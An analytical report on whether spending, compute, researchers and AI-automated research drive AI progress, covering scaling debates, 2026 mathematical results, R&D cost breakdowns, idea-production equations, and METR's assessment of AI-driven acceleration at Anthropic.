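Better models may matter more than larger budgets. By the end of October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single release of over 700 proofs that OpenAI obtained using an internal model. AI companies disclose little about how they obtain such results, so outsiders can't separate the effect of a better model from that of a larger budget.

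The costs that companies publish can mislead if they cover only successes. OpenAI announced ten mathematical results in August 2026 that cost an estimated $2,000 to generate, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems*. But eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that OpenAI also failed to solve other major problems, and did not disclose how many or what those attempts cost. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which searches for proofs in Lean, spent a few hundred dollars on each Erdős problem it solved, according to *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026). It solved nine of the 353 it attempted. If each failure cost as much as a success, the real cost per solution was about 39 times higher.

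### The case against scaling

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since 2022 that larger models and more data will not lead to AGI. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) writes that scaling laws measure how well a model predicts words, which can improve without genuine comprehension. He also points out that scaling laws are observations that may stop holding, as Moore's law for computer chips arguably did. As an example, he cites Grok 3, which xAI trained with 15 times the compute of Grok 2. The model still invented facts and made mistakes in basic mathematics and spelling.

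The Grok example is consistent with the scaling laws. With an exponent of 0.05, 15 times the compute reduces the error by only about 13 percent, so the model should still be expected to make mistakes. The example is evidence against the belief that one more large training run would make models reliable.

Marcus accepted that longer reasoning would help for a while on some problems. He expected gains mostly in mathematics and programming, where developers can generate huge amounts of verified training data, and doubted that the same methods would work on open-ended real-world problems. He thought scaling might be part of the solution, and urged investors to fund new ideas alongside it.

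LeCun publicly mocked Marcus's claim in 2022 but now also rejects language models as a route to human-level intelligence. He objects to their design, so he would not expect a larger version to solve the problem. In a survey of researchers that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025, 76 percent of 475 respondents also considered it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

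Models have improved greatly since then on tests that were meant to be hard for them. ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge. The best models scored in the low single digits when the test appeared in March 2025 and more than 50 percent by December. Progress has also been fast on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved 13 percent of it in a single run, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath’s toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 88 percent on a revised version in 2026. Earlier that year, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had scored below 10 percent.

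OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 problems in the original Tier 4. This could have given its models an advantage, but GPT-5 Pro's results show no sign of one. Five of the eight problems it solved over two runs were among the 20 that OpenAI had not seen.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Many mathematicians considered this 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers the most important open problem in their field. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the organization that develops Lean had "full confidence" in it, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. In August, Anthropic had reported that Claude could not resolve the hypothesis, though its attempt led to a related result. Forecasters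 had expected a proof around 2035, according to a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that AGI has arrived, because Alpöge had to guide the work for months. Alpöge's account partly supports Marcus, since Alpöge chose the general approach, though Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. It is also unclear how much the proof depended on money, because, as Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out, Alpöge has not said how much of Anthropic's computing power he used.

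These results suggest that Marcus was wrong in 2025 to think AI companies were achieving only "mild improvements". They are weaker evidence against his doubts about open-ended problems, because mathematics is one of the fields where he expected the methods to work. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

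Skill in mathematics does not fully carry over to programming, even though computers can check many answers in both fields. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 points on the institute's index of mathematical ability in September 2026. It scored 164 on the software engineering index, behind Claude Fable 5.1 with 167.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as scaling. Training models to reason with reinforcement learning was a new method, but it needed large amounts of compute and worked better as developers used more. Sceptics can therefore count it as one of the new ideas they asked for, while supporters can see it as another thing to scale. The distinction makes little difference to the argument about investment, as long as money also pays for new methods.

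### Reliability, learning and unclear goals

A model that succeeds one time in three is useful when a computer can check its work and reject the failures, as it can with mathematical proofs. Most other work has no such check. A company that asks the same model for a business plan would get a poor one two times out of three, and might not find out until it had acted on it. Paying for more attempts helps much less here, because someone still has to recognize the good answer. Reliability therefore matters more outside mathematics, which is one reason to pay attention to the gap between METR's time horizons at 50 and 80 percent success.

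Benchmarks are also a poor test of whether a model can learn on the job. Astra disproved problem 74 six times, with three distinct arguments, starting from scratch each time. A mathematician who had solved it once would remember the solution and use it on related problems. To test this, evaluators would have to follow a model through weeks or months of connected work and see whether it improved.

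A benchmark needs a precise question, but real projects often have unclear goals. Even in mathematics, somebody has to make the question precise. Lean can check that a proof is valid, but a mathematician has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem (SiliconANGLE, 2026). One of the Erdős problems that AlphaProof Nexus attempted used the word "density" without specifying which kind. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the system disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under another, and the question remains open under a third.

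Choosing what to work on is harder still. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their benchmark tests only whether a model can solve problems people have already found. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, discovering what to prove is often much harder than proving it.

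## How spending produces new research ideas

Better methods have increased effective compute almost as much as larger training runs have, so the argument that investment could accelerate progress depends heavily on whether spending produces better methods. Developers spend their research money mainly on renting compute for experiments and hiring people to design them.

### Where research money goes

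Epoch AI estimates that only about 10 percent of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024 paid for the final training runs of models the company released or announced. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data, basic research and similar work.

Neither figure is exact. The $5 billion is based on documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last months of the year. They listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, so OpenAI would have spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024.

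Among the final training runs, GPT-4.5 has the most uncertain cost. Epoch AI believes OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, which gives a range of about $130 million to $1.2 billion. Even $1.2 billion would be less than a quarter of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) made the same comparison for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that published detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026.

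| Company | Period | Research and development compute ($ million) | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | 5,000 | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | 216 | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | 141 | 22.6% |

The companies' accounts give the totals, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs from the number of operations, the speed of the chips and the rental price. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12 percent. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

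If experiments cost about nine times as much as the final run, a rival that learns which ones worked can build a similar model for far less. So part of a leading developer's research spending also speeds up its competitors. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments and therefore spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to test it.

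### Researchers and their pay

The Chinese AI companies MiniMax and Z.ai both spend much more on compute than on staff. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax spent $142 million on research and development compute and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent $183 million on compute and $72 million on staff in the first half of the year. The staff figures include people who don't do research, so the difference between spending on compute and spending on research staff is even larger. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and development compute in 2025, and about $2.9 billion on staff and all other costs except inference. The Anthropic figures are less reliable because they come from press reports of the company's projections.

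A few researchers cost far more than the average. In June 2025 Altman said Meta had offered OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. At $2 per GPU-hour, one such bonus would rent about 5,700 H100s for a year. A company would make such an offer only if it expected one person to be worth as much as that compute.

When a researcher changes companies, the new employer's gain can be very different from the effect on overall progress. If a researcher leaves OpenAI for Meta, Meta gains roughly what OpenAI loses. Total research rises only if the person gets more done in the new job, perhaps because more compute is available there. The researcher also knows which experiments failed, which can save the new employer from repeating them, but the old team may lose months finding a replacement.

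Frontier developers have also hired many people from outside this group of companies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that total staff at these companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. The companies couldn't all have grown this fast by hiring from one another, so most of the new employees must have come from universities, other technology companies and elsewhere.

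Spending therefore increased the frontier developers' staff, but it is less clear how much it increased the total number of researchers. A professor who joins Anthropic was already doing research, though usually with much less compute, and many new employees work in sales or support. This growth also can't last long. A company with 1,000 employees that tripled its staff every year would have 243,000 after five years.

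### An equation for research progress

Economists use a simple equation, developed by Charles Jones in 1995, to describe how research inputs become new ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, apply it to AI:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × (E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ

- *A* is the gain from algorithmic progress, and *dA/dt* is the speed at which it rises.
- *E* is research compute.
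- *L* is research labor, the number of researchers. (In the scaling law, *L* stood for a model's error.)
- *α* is the weight of labor relative to compute, between 0 and 1.
- *λ* describes how much extra input speeds up discovery. If it is 1, twice the compute and twice the researchers make discoveries twice as fast. It is below 1 if they partly duplicate each other's work.
- *β* describes how much harder it gets to improve *A* by a further 1 percent as *A* rises. Economists have found this kind of increasing difficulty in many other fields.

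Whitfill and colleagues mostly use a version in which compute is the only input, so *α* is 0. Dividing both sides by *A* gives its growth rate:

growth rate of *A* ∝ E^λ / A^β

If research compute stays constant, the right side shrinks as *A* rises, so methods keep improving but ever more slowly. For *A* to grow at a steady rate, *E^λ* has to grow exactly as fast as *A^β*. The growth rate of *E^λ* is *λ* times that of *E*, and the growth rate of *A^β* is *β* times that of *A*. In the steady state, therefore,

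growth rate of *A* = (λ/β) × growth rate of *E*

These are logarithmic growth rates, so a quantity that quadruples every year has a rate of ln 4, or about 1.39. If research compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve 3.5-fold, then *λ/β* is ln 3.5 / ln 4, or about 0.9. If compute growth then falls to twofold a year, algorithms will improve by a factor of 2^0.9, or about 1.9, each year.

The next table assumes that training compute and research compute grow at the same rate.

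| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3.5-fold | 14-fold | 2.6 |
| 3-fold | 2.7-fold | 8.1-fold | 3.3 |
| 2-fold | 1.9-fold | 3.7-fold | 5.2 |
| 1.5-fold | 1.4-fold | 2.2-fold | 8.9 |

If algorithms kept improving 3.5-fold a year while compute only doubled, a combined thousandfold increase would take about 3.6 years instead of 5.2. The slowdown in compute growth would also take time to affect algorithms. If *λ* is 1, the equation implies that about half of the adjustment to twofold growth would happen in the first year.

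The example assumes that growth in compute caused the improvement in algorithms, but the historical data can't confirm this. Compute grew and algorithms improved steadily over the same years, so a model in which algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year regardless of compute would fit the data equally well. Whitfill and colleagues tested another part of their theory, the link between training compute and time horizons, on two families of models. The results were broadly consistent with the theory, but they don't show that research compute produces better algorithms.

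The version with labor gives a smaller effect. The steady state becomes

growth rate of *A* = (λ/β) × [(1−α) × growth rate of *E* + α × growth rate of *L*]

Whitfill and colleagues use estimates for OpenAI of 0.67 for *α* and 0.95 for *λ/β*, with staff growing 1.6-fold a year. If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold and hiring continued as before, the gain from algorithms would fall from about 2.1-fold to 1.7-fold a year. But a company that can't afford more chips may also stop hiring, which would move the result back toward the simpler version's.

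### Gains that depend on scale

In the equation, *A* rises only through new research. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the rise may instead have come from applying a few discoveries at ever larger scale.

A 2024 study led by Anson Ho estimated that training methods for language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To try to explain this gain, researchers later trained small models with and without particular innovations and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error. Most of the innovations saved less than half the compute. Together they made training 7.9 times as efficient as it was with an older design, but multiplying their separate gains would have given 21.7, so some innovations evidently help less when others are already in place.

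Gundlach and colleagues then compared two model designs at a range of sizes. The older one, the LSTM, reads a text in order and keeps a running memory of it. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and most language models now use, compares all the words in a passage directly. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy error target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the Transformer's advantage grew with scale.

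The other large change was the Chinchilla correction of 2022, after which developers trained models on more text relative to their size. The earlier method worked nearly as well for small models, so the correction brought little benefit until training runs became large.

| Change | Estimated gain in efficiency at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352-fold |
| From the old recipe to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold |
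| All other changes included | 2.6-fold |
| Total | 3,360-fold |

The total gain of 3,360-fold is the product of the three gains before rounding. Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues use logarithms to calculate each one's share. The first two account for 88 percent (ln(352 × 3.7) / ln 3,360). For a tiny training run of 10^16 FLOP, the total gain over the same years might have been only 20-fold.

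If they are right, a developer that used the same methods every year but trained larger models would appear to make algorithmic progress, at least when measured against an LSTM. Spending would produce these gains through larger training runs, and research compute would matter less than the equation implies. A slowdown in compute would still slow the gains.

The reconstruction extrapolates to the 2023 scale of about 10^22 FLOP, more than 100,000 times as large as the biggest LSTM runs. The Transformer's advantage might grow more slowly over that range than it did in the experiments. Researchers have also spent years learning to train large Transformers well, and similar work on LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. Even the reconstructed total is 6.5 times smaller than the estimate it was meant to explain.

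Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favored large training runs, but they offer another explanation. Developers expected to have more compute every year, so they had reason to look for methods that work well at scale, and they could test what they found. If compute had stopped growing, they might have looked for methods that get more out of small runs, as university laboratories do. In that case, a slowdown in compute would change which ideas researchers find and might have less effect on how many they find.

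This reply is plausible but hard to test, because no frontier developer has had to work for years with a fixed amount of compute. One piece of evidence for it, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), is that models improved over the previous year although training compute barely grew. Epoch AI considers better data the most likely reason.

Data could explain much of the earlier progress too. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared improvements in training data and model design since GPT-2. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on a small collection of web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Developers have since drawn on the whole internet and trained separate models to pick out the most useful text. The comparison suggests that better data produced most of the gains in pre-training up to 2024, though Patel and Han call this a naive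 reading.

Gundlach and colleagues did not test the effect of data, and the idea-production equation has no term for it. Yet Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Some of what forecasters call algorithmic progress may therefore come from spending on data rather than on compute or researchers' pay.

### How fast algorithms improve

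Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. In February 2026, Epoch's best guess was tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

| Source | Yearly gain | Range | What the estimate covers |
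|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | Not given as a yearly range | Selected changes in pre-training, 2012–2023 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 1.9 to 37 | All training, measured by time horizons |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | All training, measured by benchmark scores |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | All training, a best guess |

The ranges are wide because nobody can observe algorithmic progress directly. Researchers measure how much models have improved, subtract the part that extra training compute explains, and attribute the rest to better methods and data. The result depends on how much they think compute contributes. Using Meta's Llama 2 models to estimate that contribution, Ho and colleagues found that algorithms improved about fourfold a year. Using Llama 3.1, they found about twentyfold, and they could not explain the difference.

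Developers have also published little about the compute they use, especially in post-training. Many estimation methods assume that all companies have equally good algorithms at a given time. If companies with better algorithms also train larger models, researchers can attribute gains to the wrong cause. Epoch AI cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for this could make the progress in one of its earlier estimates up to nine times slower.

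*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher estimate, that the compute needed to match an existing capability falls about 60-fold a year. The paper is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Companies that are catching up can copy known methods or train on a leading model's answers, so this rate is a poor guide to how fast the leaders make discoveries.

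The uncertainty changes what the equation predicts. If compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve 2.1-fold, *λ/β* is about 0.5. If algorithms improve tenfold, *λ/β* is about 1.7. Slowing compute growth to twofold would reduce the yearly gain from algorithms to about 1.4-fold in the first case and 3.2-fold in the second. In both cases, the logarithmic growth rate of algorithmic progress halves, because the simple version of the equation makes it proportional to that of compute.

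### Is compute or talent scarcer?

An idea can be very cheap to test. Gundlach and colleagues' largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, which one H100 can perform in roughly an hour for about $2. At a similar scale, they found that the Transformer already outperformed the LSTM. If such small experiments were enough, good ideas would be the scarce input, and companies would gain more from hiring researchers than from renting chips.

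But cheap discoveries may be unrepresentative. Researchers remember the experiment that worked, but the cost of finding it includes all the ones that failed. Researchers are also more likely to find ideas whose benefits appear at small scale. A method that does worse in small models but better in large ones would fail a small-scale test, and researchers would probably abandon it, so nobody knows how many such methods exist.

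Small experiments can also mislead the field. Before Chinchilla, developers followed a recipe from the scaling laws of 2020, and later studies traced its errors partly to the small size of the models in the experiments. Better analysis of the same runs might have caught some of those errors, so a lack of compute was not the only cause. Still, researchers saw how much the errors mattered only when they trained much larger models.

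Spending patterns provide another test. If a company divides its budget well, the last dollar it spends on compute produces as much progress as the last dollar it spends on staff. Cunningham and colleagues show that each input's share of research spending then equals its weight in the equation. Staff account for 25 to 28 percent of what MiniMax and Z.ai spend on staff and R&D compute, which implies that *α* is at most about 0.3. Whitfill and colleagues use 0.67 for OpenAI.

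With an *α* of 0.67, a company that lost half its research compute could make up for it with about 40 percent more researchers, but with an *α* of 0.25 it would need eight times as many as before. The two values come from different companies and methods, and lower salaries in China may reduce the staff share there. A company's budget also reflects its managers' beliefs about compute and staff, which may be wrong.

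Even the form of the equation may be wrong, because it assumes that more of one input can always make up for less of the other. In practice, testing ideas takes both chips and researchers who know what to test. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of the two inputs to measure how easily companies can replace one with the other, but the results were inconclusive, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

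A direct experiment would randomly give some research teams more compute and others more staff, then compare their results. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive. They suggest that developers could use AI systems in place of the extra staff, or ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the people, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either one alone helped little but doubling both helped a lot, a company that spent all its new money on chips would soon run short of people to use them well.

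## When money can buy AI systems that do research

If AI systems can do research, a company with enough chips no longer has to find a trained person for every new project. A human researcher needs years of education, but a developer with the necessary inference compute can start another copy of a trained model almost immediately. Money spent on chips then buys research labor too, and each better model makes that labor more productive.

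Developers already use compute this way. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor.

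### From revenue back to revenue

A developer that automates research can spend its revenue on compute, run AI researchers on that compute, use their discoveries to train a better model, and sell the model for more revenue to fund the next round. Aktiencheck's *Anthropic Aktie* reports that Anthropic took in almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the same quarter.

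The loop can stall at any step. More revenue buys little extra compute when chips and power are scarce. A better model may bring in little extra revenue if competition forces prices down. Prices for AI computing fell by about 21 percent in six weeks in late 2026, according to figures that *Anthropic Aktie* cites from the payments company Ramp.

Extra compute may also produce few discoveries. In July 2026, METR researchers led by Tom Cunningham tested how much AI agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. They estimated from interviews with contributors that human labor costs about $2,500 for each 1 percent of speed-up. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but gained almost nothing more once a run had cost a few thousand dollars, so spending a million dollars on them would probably have achieved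 little more than spending five thousand. The agents' results come from a single run, and newer models may get further.

Even when the agents do well, other parts of the work can hold up the result. As Claude came to write more of Anthropic's code, human review of that code became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, gives the size of this effect:

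overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. If AI does 80 percent of the work ten times as fast, the whole project goes 3.6 times as fast. Even if that 80 percent took no time, the project would go only five times as fast.

### When progress would keep accelerating

Cunningham and colleagues ask what would happen if a developer's staff and compute stopped growing and only its AI systems improved. If progress still kept getting faster, they would call it a self-sustaining acceleration. Automating all research would not guarantee this, because new ideas might get harder to find faster than the AI systems improved.

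The basic model has two feedbacks. Existing algorithms affect how hard it is to find the next improvement, and better algorithms also produce more capable models, which do more research. The strength of each feedback is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 percent. If a feedback runs through several steps, its strength is the product of the steps' elasticities. Progress accelerates by itself if the two strengths add up to more than 1.

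In the notation of the research equation, where *λ* describes the effect of extra input and *β* the growing difficulty of finding ideas, the condition is

(1 − *β*) + *λ* × *r* × *k* > 1

which is the same as

(*λ*/*β*) × *r* × *k* > 1

The two new quantities use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score:

- *r* is the proportional rise in research effort when a model gains one point on the index.
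- *k* is the number of points a model gains when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient (an increase of 1 in the natural logarithm).

Cunningham and colleagues set *λ*/*β* at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both grown roughly threefold a year. They estimate *k* at 6.5, so the condition requires *r* to be greater than 1/6.5. This means each additional point has to raise research effort by at least 15 percent. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

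One estimate of *r* comes from comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster, but in 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 percent per point (ln 4 / 16). At that rate, making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient would raise research effort only 1.8-fold, but keeping progress from slowing would require a 2.7-fold rise.

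They think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, which strengthens the case against a self-sustaining acceleration. But the threshold depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and estimates of that differ widely. The table shows the same calculation with other estimates of that rate, still assuming threefold growth in research inputs.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | *λ*/*β* | Rise in research effort needed per point |
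|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, for the largest training runs) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold (Cunningham and colleagues) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI) | 2.1 | 7% |

Under Epoch AI's best guess, the estimated 9 percent would already be enough, so the conclusion that the feedback is too weak is fragile. Cunningham and colleagues also think *r* has been rising, because GPT-5 helped researchers far more than GPT-2 did, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

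Their calculation also omits the revenue loop, partly for simplicity and partly because that loop is slower. A fuller version of the model includes it, and the economic feedbacks then count toward the same total of 1. On the numbers above, the research feedback contributes about 0.56. The loop through training compute alone would supply the rest if each additional point led a developer to invest about 7 percent more in compute. This assumes that chip prices don't rise, so that the money buys proportionally more chips. Revenue that one developer takes from another adds nothing to the industry's total.

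AI systems that do research might speed up progress only in some abilities, such as programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, while other abilities improved no faster than before. The acceleration could also be brief, because some improvements have a limit. For example, if the low-level programs that run on a chip already use half of its capacity, research can at most double their efficiency.

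### How much AI research AI now does

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint, the share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

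Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to grade AI-made work is risky. Claude's share of the work also does not directly measure how much it speeds up progress. Claude could lead a quarter of all tasks and still contribute little if the most important decisions were in the other three quarters.

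OpenAI said the same month that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It means by this a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and choose the priorities. The claim relies on OpenAI's own measurements. The company's next goal is an AI researcher that can advance deep learning, the general method behind today's models, by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

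Outsiders have found smaller effects. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports on the work of 41 main contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Language models estimated how long each contribution would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work, by this measure, on 8 percent of their working days, up from 2 percent a year earlier. If the estimates are right, AI must have helped on those days, but they were a small minority.

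Engineering is also only part of research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are a very small sample, and developers have since released better models. But in November, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees.

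Agents may also learn too little from experience. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* lists a test in which leading models played the same board game 30 times without improving. An agent doing research would waste a lot of compute if it learned nothing from failed experiments.

### Has Anthropic's progress doubled?

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff. It concluded that the public version of the report had understated the acceleration (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

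Using Anthropic's own version of the ECI, METR found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. With other uncertainties included, METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it is very unsure of that share.

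The two findings are closer than they look because they use different baselines. Anthropic compared its research with what it would have achieved without AI, while METR compared progress with an earlier period. If AI caused 80 percent of the increase from 1 to 1.9, progress without it would have been about 1.2 times the old rate. AI would then have multiplied the rate by about 1.6, which is less than a doubling.

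Anthropic's employees think AI helps them far more than that. In informal Slack polls, those who used its most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. They may be overestimating, but even an accurate figure would be compatible with METR's. By Amdahl's law, if AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and the rest no faster, the work as a whole would be only 1.8 times as fast.

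METR warns that the index may exaggerate general improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's index gives more weight to programming and agents than Epoch AI's does. The result also depends on models Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and no other change in pace.

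Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This weakens the idea that progress speeds up only when companies enlarge their training runs. Money may still have mattered, because experiments and AI researchers also need compute, and Anthropic's total spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year. Anthropic's staff still use AI mainly as an assistant. METR found that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but METR saw signs that this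 might soon change.

### What millions of AI researchers could add

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that a developer can't speed up research indefinitely by running more copies of a model. Two factories can produce twice as many goods as one, but two teams that make the same discovery have added little more than one would have. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results. In his model, therefore,

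useful research input = min(*N*, *P*)

where *N* is the research input available and *P* is the most that current tools can put to use at once. The research equation already allows for duplicated work, but it sets no limit on speed if *N* is large enough, while in Trammell's model anything above *P* is wasted.

Two things limit *P*. First, some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. If a project needs four training runs in sequence and each takes three months, it will take a year however many researchers work on it. More chips would let a developer run more such projects at once, but shortening any one of them would require faster chips or better methods. Second, researchers have to learn from one another's results and avoid duplicating work, which gets harder as their number grows.

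What happens after a developer automates research depends on how fast *P* rises:

| Growth of *P* | Effect on progress |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research input | Accelerates as in models without the limit |
| Faster than technology, but slower than research input | Still accelerates, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth | May settle at a higher rate without accelerating further |

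The best reply is that AI systems that do research would also get better individually. One that chose the right experiment first would need fewer experiments in sequence. Trammell agrees and adds that copies of a model can share code and records without years of training, which could raise *P* a great deal at once. The systems could also work on raising *P* further, and he cites Anthropic's development of agent teams as an example of a technology that raises it. He still expects automated research to cause a technological explosion, though its timing is harder to predict.

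Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers could train models to think differently from one another, but today's models are less varied than a human team.

The limit does not seem to be slowing Anthropic yet. METR saw no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck that would take effect within 12 months, although its view changed during the assessment and it may have missed some. Trammell himself thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back technology more than the difficulty of coordinating them has.

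Nobody has measured *P* for AI research. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. If 10,000 agents achieved little more than 1,000 did, a developer would gain more by paying for faster chips or better coordination than by adding agents.

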